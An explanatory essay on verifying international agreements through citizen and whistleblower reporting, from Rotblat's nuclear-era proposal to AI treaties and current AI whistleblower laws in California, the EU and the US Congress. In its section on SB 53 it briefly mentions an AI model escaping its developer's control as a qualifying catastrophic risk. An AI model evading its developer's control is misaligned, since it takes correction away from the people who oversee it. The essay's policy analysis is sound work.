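# Societal verification and whistleblower reporting across political regimes

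## Treaty verification, insiders and political regimes

Societal verification uses reports from citizens and professionals, rather than instruments and inspectors, to check whether a state is keeping a treaty. The name comes from Joseph Rotblat, a physicist and disarmament campaigner who wanted citizens to report their own governments' violations to an international authority. Some researchers studying possible agreements about advanced AI now propose something similar. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), for example, recommends secure channels, including anonymous ones, for people who know of secret AI projects. Such channels help only if people use them, and the decision to report is different for an engineer in Pyongyang than for one in Oslo.

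### What verification is for

Suppose two rival states would both prefer a world where neither builds a certain technology to one where both race to build it. Each would most like to build it alone, and each most fears being the only one that stopped. Signing a treaty does little to reduce that fear. A government will hold back only if it expects to learn of the other side's cheating soon enough to respond, whether by restarting its own programme or by imposing sanctions.

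Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, define verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. The verifier is the party that does the checking, either an international body or a rival state, and the inspected state is the one whose compliance is being checked. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists three purposes of verification: detecting violations, deterring them, and giving compliant states a way to show their compliance.

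How likely detection must be to deter cheating depends on what a government stands to gain and lose. Suppose it expects to gain G from a covert programme (activity that an agreement bans and that a state runs or permits in secret) if the programme stays hidden, and to lose L if the verifier exposes it in time. Let p be the detection probability, the chance that exposure comes within a stated period. Cheating is worthwhile on average when (1 − p)G is larger than pL, so the verifier has to raise p above G/(G + L). This threshold is 50 per cent if the gain equals the loss, and 90 per cent if the gain is nine times the loss. Real governments do not decide this neatly, but the more a state thinks it could gain by cheating, the better detection has to be. This makes deterrence harder for AI, where some governments may expect enormous gains.

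The timing of detection matters as much as the odds. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) want warning signs that are "early and reliable", with "early" meaning before the cheating state has gained any meaningful advantage. They trace the idea to a 1946 American report on the control of atomic energy. If a covert project needs eight months to produce a decisive lead and a truthful tip reaches the verifier in month ten, the tip proves the violation, but the other side has already lost what it signed the agreement to protect.

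### Why AI agreements would need it

No treaty between the major powers limits how capable AI may become. Pressure for one comes partly from inside the industry. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They fear that such research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. That September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, and named verifying compliance as a serious difficulty. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, nevertheless called stopping or pausing development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian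 states might then build powerful AI first.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. They made verification a key part of the draft because the parties do not trust each other. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argue that whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether states can verify compliance. They think checks on AI work in data centres could be ready within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, think verification could allow the two countries to cooperate more, though they add that some mechanisms are more mature than others.

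Governments have so far agreed on much less. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two countries would set up talks and a channel for serious AI incidents, but did not make clear which incidents would count. When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, according to *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026). They did agree that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). Someone in the command post would know whether a human had taken part, but a satellite could not detect it.

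Most proposals concentrate on computing power, or "compute", which is easier to count. The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives five reasons for this focus. Developers need compute to build the most capable systems. Outsiders can detect large clusters of chips because they are physical objects. States can restrict access to chips because nobody can copy them the way they copy code or data. Verifiers can measure compute. Finally, few companies control it, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips. An agreement can therefore cap the number of arithmetic operations used to train one system. Wasil and colleagues cite an estimate that the most powerful systems of 2024 had taken roughly 10^25 operations to train.

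Chip monitoring uses devices in or attached to AI chips, and records of the chips' locations, to check what the chips compute. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run across many sites. The method has gaps, and people might fill some of them.

### Declared and undeclared activity

Such an agreement would normally begin with each state declaring the sites that the rules cover. Inspectors can then visit those sites, count the chips, install cameras and ask to rerun a sample of the work. A state might still cheat at a declared site, for instance by disguising a forbidden training run as ordinary customer traffic, but the verifier at least knows which site to inspect.

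Inspectors have to find undeclared activity before they can inspect it, whereas they already know where declared sites are. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) build their analysis in *How to Catch a GPU* around this difference. They ask how a verifier could stop misuse at monitored sites, ensure that new chips go to such sites, and find existing chips that a state has hidden. They expect the first two tasks to stay manageable even if dangerous AI comes to need fewer chips. They expect enforcement to break down first in the search for hidden sites, because a small data centre looks much like a great many other buildings.

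As an example of what outsiders can find today, Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which used permits, company documents and satellite pictures to locate facilities holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. That is far from a full list, but Epoch AI was looking only for large sites and had no treaty powers, so the figure is a poor guide to how much a treaty verifier would miss.

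A verifier has roughly four sources of evidence, including inspections, national technical means and chip monitoring. Inspections are the most direct, but they require the inspected state's consent and a known location. National technical means, which are a state's own satellites, signals interception and other remote collection, require no consent. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) stresses their value in nuclear arms control, where they produce physical measurements that trained experts can validate independently. Chip monitoring also produces measurements, but smuggled chips are harder to catch than smuggled uranium because, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, chips give off no radiation for border guards to detect.

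Insiders, people whose work gives them direct knowledge of a programme, can know things that no instrument records, such as what a building is for, who ordered it and what the managers told the staff to say. They can also tell inspectors where a site is, so that the inspectors don't have to search for it. But an insider may misread a drawing, hold a grudge or be lying on a government's instructions. A verifier would therefore probably treat most reports as a reason to investigate, and want a photograph or a visit before accusing anyone.

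Researchers classify whistleblowers differently. Wasil and colleagues count them as national technical means because a government can encourage them without the other side's approval. The older, narrower meaning of the term covers only remote collection, and it is worth keeping because the law treats satellites and people so differently. Arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 explicitly authorise national technical means and forbid each party to interfere with the other's, but they contain no matching protection for insiders who disclose information.

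Most designers of AI agreements want people involved in verification. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors and five include whistleblower protections.

### Four ways for an insider to talk

In a hypothetical case, an engineer designs cooling systems for a construction firm in a country that has agreed to declare every site with more than a thousand AI chips. One of her projects is labeled a cold store, but its cooling load is 6 megawatts, far more than a cold store would need. By Koopmanschap and Barten's conversion, that would suit about 6,000 high-end AI chips. The load is also below the 10 megawatts above which they consider satellite detection reliable, and the site is not on her country's declared list. The verifier may therefore not learn about the site soon unless she reports it.

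An insider is a whistleblower if she deliberately reports wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, such as a regulator, a parliamentary committee, or the verifier itself if the agreement gives her a way to reach it. A law may permit this and protect her job afterwards, but a law that covers a report to her own country's regulator may not cover the same report to an international body. She bears most of the risk, but where the protection is real, her employer bears some too, because she can sue the firm for retaliation.

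If she sends the drawings to a newspaper instead, that is a leak, meaning an unauthorised disclosure, usually to the press or the public. Her motive may be the same. Her contract will almost certainly forbid it, and so will the criminal law if the project is an official secret. She again runs the main risk, and in some countries the journalist shares it. The verifier learns of the leak at the same time as the inspected state, which may start emptying the building that night.

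An insider might also defect by leaving the country, perhaps on holiday, and telling a foreign government what she knows. The country that receives her may welcome this, but her own will probably call it a crime. She may be safer abroad than at home, but her parents and former colleagues are still in the country she left. Her information starts to go out of date the day she leaves, and the government that hosts her has its own reasons to exaggerate her story or withhold it.

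An insider may instead be a recruited spy, who stays in her job and passes drawings to an intelligence officer from the rival state, perhaps for money. Her own country's law forbids this whatever kind of government it has. She is in danger for as long as the arrangement lasts, while an officer with diplomatic cover mostly risks expulsion. Her big advantage over a defector is that the foreign service can ask her to go back and check. But the service may be unable to show its evidence to anyone without exposing her, which makes her information hard to use in a treaty dispute.

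The same person could pass through several of these roles. For example, she might go to a reporter after a regulator ignores her, then flee the country after the police come to her home. Governments also don't have to accept her own account of her role. A state that regards any contact with a foreign body as espionage can prosecute a whistleblower as a spy, and whether she gets a fair hearing depends on where she lives.

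### Open and closed states

For verification, the useful way to classify regimes is by what happens to a disclosure that the government does not want. This test is narrower than the many classifications political scientists use, most of which concern elections. In an open state, the press, courts and opposition can pursue the disclosure against the government's wishes. Even if the minister insists that the building is only a cold store, a newspaper can print the drawings, an opposition politician can ask about them, and a judge can hear the engineer's case. In a closed state, the government can usually suppress the disclosure and punish its author without independent review.

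These are two extremes, and no country fully matches either. Democracies punish leaks, sometimes severely. American prosecutors use the Espionage Act of 1917 against officials who give defence secrets to the press, and British prosecutors can use the Official Secrets Act 1989. Neither law lets the accused argue that the public interest justified the disclosure. Closed states often invite complaints about corrupt local officials, because leaders in the capital want to know what their subordinates hide.

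So the subject of the disclosure matters as well as the country. A covert AI programme would most likely sit behind security clearances, in the least open part of even a very open state, and a researcher there would find it much harder to speak out than an employee of an ordinary commercial firm. The gap between two rivals in how freely such insiders can speak may therefore be smaller than the difference between their newspapers suggests, though it could still be wide. The United States and China, the pair most proposals focus on, are far apart on this scale.

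Scher and Thiergart judge whistleblower programmes and interviews "likely to be effective" and cite strong precedent. Wasil and colleagues describe the precedent of the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which pays people 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that their information brings in. An American agency runs that programme with the backing of American courts, so it offers little evidence about what an engineer would do in a country where reporting could lead to prison.

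If the cold store is in an open state, the rival may read about it within months. In a closed state, the engineer may finish her drawings and say nothing, even though both governments have signed the same text, admitted the same number of inspectors and fitted the same devices to their chips. It is unclear whether both can rely on the same agreement if insiders speak in only one of the two countries.

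## Rotblat's proposal that citizens report treaty violations

Arms control experts faced the same difficulty in the 1950s with the closed Soviet state. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian, 2023) traces the idea that citizens might help to check a treaty to a 1946 essay by Leo Szilard, a physicist who had worked on the American wartime bomb project. Rotblat, who had worked on the same project, took up the idea in a 1992 article and made the full case in a book chapter, *Societal Verification* (Rotblat, 1993).

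### Forerunners

Lewis Bohn wrote a memorandum on the subject in 1956 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military. RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960) describes the approach as looking for violations "in people, not in places". Bohn wanted every party to a treaty to make hiding a violation from the verifier a crime under its own law. Each government would also have to publicise that law, and failing to do so would count as a major violation.

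Seymour Melman, who taught industrial engineering at Columbia University, came to a similar idea in *Inspection for Disarmament* (1958). He estimated that 200 to 400 large missiles could devastate any of the world's bigger countries, and that building them would take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years of labour. A government could hardly keep so many people quiet, and a single defector could reveal the project. Under his method, which he called "inspection by the people", citizens would write to the inspectors by ordinary post. The inspectors would regularly send themselves test letters from all over the country to check whether anyone was tampering with the mail.

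At about the same time, Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn drafted a revised UN Charter that would oblige anyone who learned of a violation to report it to a UN inspection service. The draft forbade states to punish people who reported violations and, like Szilard's later scheme, provided for rewards and a new home abroad.

Szilard (1961), in *On Disarmament*, worried that people would stop looking if there was nothing to find, and proposed a game to keep them alert. The American government would appoint small committees to hide real bombs and rockets, and pay the members a bonus for every year that theirs stayed hidden. For each hidden weapon, it would give the verifier a sealed envelope describing the hiding place, mixed in with envelopes that held blank paper. Citizens would earn a reward for each find. From time to time, other governments could open a random sample of perhaps fifty envelopes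 and estimate how long a bomb usually stayed hidden. Szilard reasoned that a bomb hidden outside the game would be just as easy to find as one hidden inside it, so the game would measure the probability of detection. His committees could lie, cheat and threaten, but a government hiding bombs in earnest could also imprison people, so the game would probably have overestimated that probability.

Interest in citizen reporting faded later in the 1960s. Bansak (2012) links the decline to a more intense Cold War and to the arrival of reconnaissance satellites, which gave verification experts something else to work on. Rotblat thought the end of the Cold War gave the idea a second chance. Inspectors had also just discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear programme for years, mostly outside the reach of routine international inspections.

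### The premises of Rotblat's argument

Rotblat writes that verification that is 90 to 95 per cent effective is generally acceptable for most weapons. In a world without nuclear weapons, however, a state that kept even a few could blackmail everyone else, so the error has to be close to zero. He expected technical methods to improve a great deal but doubted that they would ever become that accurate.

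People would have to make up this large difference. Suppose instruments would expose a covert programme with probability t and reports from people would expose it with probability s. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − t)(1 − s). With t at 95 per cent, s has to reach 80 per cent to bring the total to 99 per cent. But the two may not be independent, because a state that is good at deceiving inspectors may also be good at frightening its citizens. The total would then be lower than the formula gives.

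Rotblat expects reports to be so reliable because hiding a nuclear arsenal, or preparing to build one, takes complex facilities and many people with specialised skills. Melman's figures support this for a fleet of missiles but not for a handful of warheads. Portnoy (1971), in *Arms Control Procedure*, pointed out that a few scientists and politicians could defeat a total ban by assembling three or four bombs that fit in suitcases. Melman had asked three teams to plan ways of cheating. One concluded that the best chance was to hide existing weapons while disarmament was still getting under way, and Melman agreed. Because hiding a warhead takes far fewer people than making one, Rotblat's premise is weakest for the violation that led him to demand near-certainty.

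Having many workers also matters less if they don't know what they are working on. Portnoy cited the wartime German V-2 rocket, which had more than 80,000 parts, and asked how many of the people making such parts would recognise a violation. He thought the number could be especially small in the Soviet Union, where officials gave people only the information they needed for their jobs. Like Melman, he proposed that the verifier advertise the warning signs, such as unusually fine machining tolerances.

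In most countries it is a crime to tell a foreign body about secret weapons work, so Rotblat wanted a clause in the treaty obliging every party to make such reporting a right and a civic duty under national law. Some saw this as an attack on sovereignty. He replied that every treaty gives some sovereignty away, and that even the British parliament had accepted the precedence of European Community law. He suggested putting the clause into every new treaty to see whether governments would accept it.

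Portnoy doubted that a legal duty would achieve much. He thought a citizen whose superiors' instructions conflict with the law would probably do nothing, particularly if circumstances have changed and the violation now seems justified. Rotblat accepted that persuading people would take a considerable educational effort. But he believed that enough would come forward, because most people fear nuclear war and a few genuine reports are enough to start an investigation.

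### Public reports and registers of scientists

Rotblat wanted members of the public to report whatever they happened to learn, and scientists and engineers to keep an organised watch. He called this organised watch "whistle blowing", although many participants would not be insiders. Scientists' and engineers' organisations would keep a register of experts and note who had changed jobs or stopped publishing. They would also look for universities starting projects without a clear reason, firms hiring more young engineers than their stated business required, and bulk orders of certain equipment. Rotblat thought they could do this without appearing to spy on colleagues.

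In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb. He could notice this because physicists had published freely until shortly before. Rotblat's scheme needs the same openness, so he wanted states to close or convert weapons laboratories such as Livermore in the United States and Chelyabinsk in Russia. If a state may still do some research in secret, a physicist who stops publishing could be doing legal work.

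Rotblat also worried that a large number of false reports could overwhelm the verifier or even set off an international crisis, and that a government planning to cheat might send them deliberately to discredit the system. He proposed ignoring all anonymous reports, checking each informant's good faith before acting, and perhaps punishing deliberate lies. His concern about false reports also made him wary of paying for information.

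Portnoy took as his model the European Commission on Human Rights, which accepted complaints from individuals against their own governments. Of the more than 4,600 applications it had received since 1953, it had rejected about 95 per cent without asking the accused government for comment and sent only about 18 to a higher body. For arms control, he suggested passing each report to the rival state, which could compare it with its own intelligence before anyone confronted the accused government. This would filter out many baseless reports, but it would also give the informant's words, and perhaps her identity, to her country's main adversary. Her government could then more easily call her a spy.

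### The 1958 poll

Rotblat's main evidence that people would report violations came from a survey in Melman's book. William Evan, a sociologist at Columbia, designed it. Gallup's American institute and its affiliates carried out the interviews in five countries in March 1958, and a national newspaper did the same in Japan. The first question was whether people favoured a worldwide organisation that would inspect every country to make sure none made nuclear bombs or missiles. The second was whether it should be each person's duty to report secret attempts to make them. The third was whether they would themselves report it if they knew that "someone" in their country was secretly trying to make forbidden weapons.

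| Country | People interviewed | Favour inspection (%) | Favour a duty to report (%) | Would report (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,610 | 70 | 73 | 80 |
| Great Britain | 1,000 | 72 | 54 | 50 |
| France | 287 | 85 | 74 | 63 |
| West Germany | 282 | 92 | 86 | 73 |
| India | 250 | 78 | 71 | 63 |
| Japan | 200 | 91 | 80 | 83 |

Rotblat emphasised that 84 per cent of scientists and engineers said they would report a violation, against 69 per cent of everyone else. A real difference would matter because scientists and engineers are the people most likely to recognise a violation. But the survey included only 51 of them across all six countries, so the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower. Nationality may also explain part of the gap. Americans were much more willing to report than Britons, so a group with a larger share of Americans would look more willing regardless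 of occupation. Rotblat also wrote that men and women answered alike, which was roughly true in the United States and Britain but not in India, where 69 per cent of men and 44 per cent of women said they would report.

The wording is a bigger problem than the sample. As Portnoy noticed, nobody knows how many people took "someone" to include their own government. Reporting a gang that was hiding a bomb would involve no disloyalty to one's government. The American answers suggest that many people had something like this in mind, since more Americans would report a violation than favoured the inspections. Some who opposed inspection said nobody could trust the Russians, while those willing to report tended to say people should obey the law.

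Evan himself warned that answers to a new and hypothetical question are a weak guide to behaviour. Melman replied that support would still be massive if only half of those who said yes followed through. That would be reassuring if the whole public knew about the covert programme, but in practice only a few hundred people might know, and the managers would have chosen many of them for their discretion.

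All six countries polled were democracies. Evan regretted that he could not poll people in the Soviet Union and its allies. A 1964 survey in Norway also found strong support, but Norway was a democracy too. Rotblat suggested repeating the poll in the former Soviet countries and in states that wanted nuclear weapons.

### Would it work in Saddam Hussein's Iraq?

Rotblat knew that most people expected citizens' reporting to fail in dictatorships, and he answered them with the case of Iraq under Saddam Hussein. He imagines a future in which nearly every state has signed a treaty that abolishes nuclear weapons and includes the reporting clause. If Iraq refuses to join, other states will take this as a declaration that it wants the bomb, and will use sanctions and import controls to stop it. If it joins, it has to accept monitoring offices on its soil, and Iraqis will find it easier to report.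 Either way, he argues, a secret programme becomes much less likely to succeed.

A state's refusal to join a treaty gives other states some evidence of its intentions. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and all three built nuclear weapons. But Cuba stayed out until 2002 and built none. The reporting clause would make refusal even harder to interpret, because a dictator with no interest in nuclear weapons might still stay out to avoid having an office in his capital where his subjects could talk to foreigners in private.

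Sanctions have a mixed record too. Iraq did not rebuild its nuclear programme under the severe sanctions and inspections of the 1990s, but North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Rotblat's threat works best against a medium-sized country that depends on imports, and would be much less convincing against the United States or China.

The other branch of the argument is weaker. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspectors when it ran its secret programme in the 1980s, so signing did not prevent it from cheating. Rotblat would reply that the new regime would have offices where people could report. An office helps only if an engineer can reach it unobserved, and the secret police could prevent that by watching the door. Melman's test letters would show whether the post was arriving, and chemical checks on the paper and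 glue might show whether someone had opened it. Neither would protect an engineer whose superiors could work out who had written. Portnoy, who was fairly optimistic about the scheme, thought there was probably no way to free people from the fear of informal punishment.

Rotblat finally argues that a few genuine reports would be enough. This is true, and it is the strongest part of his argument, since even a very frightened country may contain a few people brave enough to report. But his rule against anonymous reports would require them to give their names. That rule can work in an open state, where courts offer informants some protection, but in Iraq it would have silenced most of the people the scheme depended on. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* instead recommends anonymous channels, which means accepting more hoaxes.

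Earlier writers were more cautious about closed states. Melman thought that inspection in the Soviet sphere would have to rely almost entirely on the inspectors, although their presence might slowly encourage people to help. Nikita Khrushchev said publicly in September 1960 that he would sign a proposal for popular reporting at any time. Szilard discussed the idea with him that October and came away convinced that the Soviet government would consider it seriously, but less sure that it could make the scheme work. Citizens may not trust a request to report violations from a government that has spent decades teaching them to keep quiet.

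Portnoy also reports an argument that autocracy would produce more informants than democracy, presumably because more people have reason to resent the government. Resentment could give more people a motive to inform, but it does little to show that they would have the opportunity. A poll like Evan's could not settle the question, because people in a closed state have good reason to lie to pollsters.

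### Loyalty to mankind

Even where reporting is safe, many people would find it shameful. Rotblat observed that children don't tell on their brothers and sisters, and that trade unionists who expose unfair practices may find that nobody will speak to them. He thought such codes against informing hold groups together but also protect the bullies within them.

Rotblat argued that people's loyalties extend to larger groups as they come to depend on them. A person can be loyal to a family, a profession and a nation at once, but the larger group takes precedence because it can provide greater security. In his view, because nuclear war threatens the whole species, people now need a loyalty to mankind that ranks above loyalty to the nation. He believed that scientists were already close to having this loyalty because their work crosses borders.

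Citizens who report treaty violations have no international police force to protect them. A nation can protect its citizens, though it sometimes does so badly, but an international authority could do little for an engineer once the police had arrested her. She also has a respectable patriotic reason to keep quiet. If she exposes her own country's programme while engineers on the other side stay silent about theirs, she may leave her country weaker and the world no safer. The line between whistleblowing and espionage can also look blurred in Rotblat's examples. He listed the exile of the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov and the imprisonment of the Israeli technician Mordechai Vanunu as punishments for following one's conscience, but he also listed the execution of the Rosenbergs, whom an American court had convicted of conspiring to pass secrets to the Soviet Union.

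Szilard and Portnoy tried to base reporting on patriotism instead of loyalty to mankind. They argued that if a treaty benefits the country, an official who breaks it is harming the country, and a patriot should report him. Szilard wanted the American president to say so on television and to blame any violations on overzealous subordinates. The 1958 survey gives this approach some support. Evan also questioned members of the American Legion, a patriotic veterans' organisation, and 59 per cent said they would report a violation. He concluded that many people were probably thinking about peace or obeying the law rather than any authority above the nation. But the appeal to patriotism works only if people believe that their government wants to know about violations. Szilard doubted that Soviet citizens would believe this, because they would find it hard to imagine any agency acting against the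 government's orders.

### What became of the idea

Rose Gottemoeller, then the senior arms control official at the US State Department, revived the idea in a different form, suggesting that sensors in phones and tablets could let ordinary people help detect violations. Thousands of devices shaking at once, for example, might reveal an underground nuclear test. She also imagined a government inviting its own citizens to help prove that it was not hiding missiles, which resembles Szilard's game. Bansak welcomed the combination of physical and human evidence, and quoted Gottemoeller's warning about technical, legal and political barriers.

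This version requires less courage, since a phone can record a tremor without its owner deciding to accuse anyone. But it loses much of what Rotblat wanted, because he defined societal verification as everything other than technical monitoring, and a network of phones is technical monitoring, even if citizens carry the phones.

While governments were negotiating a treaty to prohibit nuclear weapons, Mian, Patton and Glaser (2017) returned to Rotblat's original proposal in *Addressing Verification in the Nuclear Ban Treaty*. They called for a "Rotblat clause" that would oblige citizens to report banned activity and protect those who did. They thought it would be especially useful for exposing research and development. The negotiators did not agree to it. About 130 states took part in the talks, none of them nuclear-armed, and all but seven already had comprehensive inspection agreements in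 force with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Nuclear-armed states are unlikely to be more willing to accept the clause, although the negotiators also disagreed about how much verification of any kind the treaty should contain.

Meanwhile, private groups had taken on some of the monitoring, using commercial satellite pictures and public records. Al-Sayed and colleagues, who organised a workshop on the subject at Princeton University in 2023, argue that this work has moved far from Rotblat's purpose, which was for citizens to hold their own governments to account. Most of the groups are in the United States and Western Europe, and they tend to look at countries that already worry Western governments. An official concern leads analysts to buy pictures of a site, the press reports what they find, politicians demand an investigation, and the investigation raises new questions about the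 same country. Al-Sayed and colleagues warn that monitoring without Rotblat's purpose may increase distrust between states.

They are right about where the satellites point, but Western analysts have sometimes scrutinized their own side too. In 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American campaign group, began publishing detailed reference books on nuclear weapons. The first volume covered United States forces, and later volumes covered those of the Soviet Union and China.

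## Legal protection for employees who report AI companies

Rotblat wanted a treaty clause that would give people a legal right to report to an international authority. AI employees today have more modest rights, mostly to report a company to a government that already has power over it. California and the European Union have such rules in force, and the US Congress has considered a national version.

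### How the demand arose

In 2024 the press revealed that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, even on the basis of public facts. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), a commentary by advocates of stronger protection. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the legal research institute LawAI, reports that OpenAI apologised and promised to drop the terms from future contracts.

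That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns. They also said ordinary whistleblower laws were little help, because those laws protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the risks the signatories feared were legal. Whistleblowers also wrote to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* reports that they alleged OpenAI's agreements required staff to get approval before disclosing anything to federal authorities. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements.

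The complaint about risks that break no law is harder to address than a bad contract. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that American AI companies have no general duty to disclose alarming behaviour they discover in testing if it has not yet caused concrete harm. The government may therefore hear of a danger only if an employee reports it, and the employee may break a contract by reporting something lawful.

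### California's SB 53

California tried to deal with this in SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models that took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to qualify, though the list has probably grown since.

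What an employee may report depends on her job, but an older California law lets any employee report a violation of law to a government agency or a superior. SB 53 added to the violations employees can report by requiring developers to disclose serious incidents within 15 days and forbidding them to mislead the public about catastrophic risks. An accountant who learns that her company has hidden a serious incident can therefore report it.

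Only a "covered employee" may also report a danger that breaks no law. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines this as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The definition could cover a small safety team or a large share of the staff, and LawAI expects that a court may have to decide which. The danger must also come from a "catastrophic risk", meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model would have to cause the harm in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A cyberattack that a person told the model to carry out does not count, however large.

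A covered employee can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, her superior, or a covered colleague with power to investigate, according to the text of the law on FindLaw. The law does not explicitly protect her if she goes to a newspaper. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an anonymous internal channel and send the person who reported a monthly update. But LawAI points out that nothing explicitly bars a company from trying to identify her. Identifying her may be quick if only a dozen people can use the channel.

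An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. She has to show that her report contributed to the retaliation, and the company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues and can make it pay her lawyers if she wins. The state can also fine the company, but only up to $10,000 per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much about every ten minutes, so the prospect of a lawsuit is probably a stronger deterrent.

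Legislators narrowed the bill shortly before passing it. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a September hearing, lists the changes. Legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, limited most reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm, and exempted "lawful activity of the federal government". They also cut the maximum penalty for breaking the law's other rules from $10 million to $1 million. They broadened the bill in one respect, by requiring a risk to more than 50 people instead of more than 100.

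Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames the late amendments for weakening the law. Employees can now report a hidden incident that no law previously required the company to disclose, so "illusion" is too strong. But contractors' loss of protection is serious, because AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. The law would also do little for the cooling engineer in the earlier example, even if she lived in California. She works for a construction firm, not an AI developer, so she would be protected for reporting a violation of law but not for reporting a lawful danger.

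### The European rules

The European Union relies on a general whistleblower directive from 2019, which each member state must write into its own law. From August 2026, the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, extends the directive to cover violations of the Act.

The directive protects many more people than SB 53 does. It covers employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and people who work for a company's suppliers. It also protects relatives and colleagues who might suffer because of a report. LawAI regrets that SB 53 leaves out relatives, because in the San Francisco area both members of a couple often work in AI.

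A person qualifies for protection under the directive if she has reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and concerns a breach of the AI Act. The directive doesn't cover reports of a danger that breaks no rule, and neither did California's older law. The AI Act narrows this gap by requiring the makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a company that ignores a grave danger may be in breach.

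Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, an employee can report inside the company, to a national authority or to an EU body. In November 2025 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, opened an online reporting tool for people who work with the developers of such models. They can write in any official EU language, stay anonymous and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The directive also protects people who go public in some circumstances, for example when an authority has failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger.

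If her employer dismisses her, it has to prove that it had a reason other than her report. National courts decide on compensation, so the amount varies by country. An engineer in San Francisco could also write to the AI Office, but her protection against dismissal would have to come mainly from American law.

### The proposed federal law

In May 2025 Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator, and five colleagues from both parties introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers nationwide. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any business, so the cooling engineer would qualify. It would protect her for reporting a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security weakness that might let someone steal an advanced system, or a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public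 safety, public health or national security.

The bill does not require any particular number of deaths. Federal law has applied the same standard to government employees for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues say that courts have not interpreted it as requiring a catastrophe. This standard suits a new technology better than California's does, because an engineer may know that a model is dangerous without knowing whether it would kill 40 people or 60.

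An employee could report an AI company to a regulator, the police, the Attorney General, any member of Congress or her own superiors. If the company retaliated, she would complain to the Department of Labor, and if the department had not decided within 180 days, she could ask a federal court for a jury trial. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. No contract could take these rights away or force her into private arbitration.

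The Senate sent the bill to a committee on the day Grassley introduced it, and BillTrack50 (2025) records no later action. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons tried to amend the annual defence bill with text that Sayidali and colleagues describe as nearly identical to Grassley's bill. The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June notes that the amendment was "ordered to lie on the table", meaning senators could take it up later. Three weeks later Senate Democrats blocked the defence bill because they objected to the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026).

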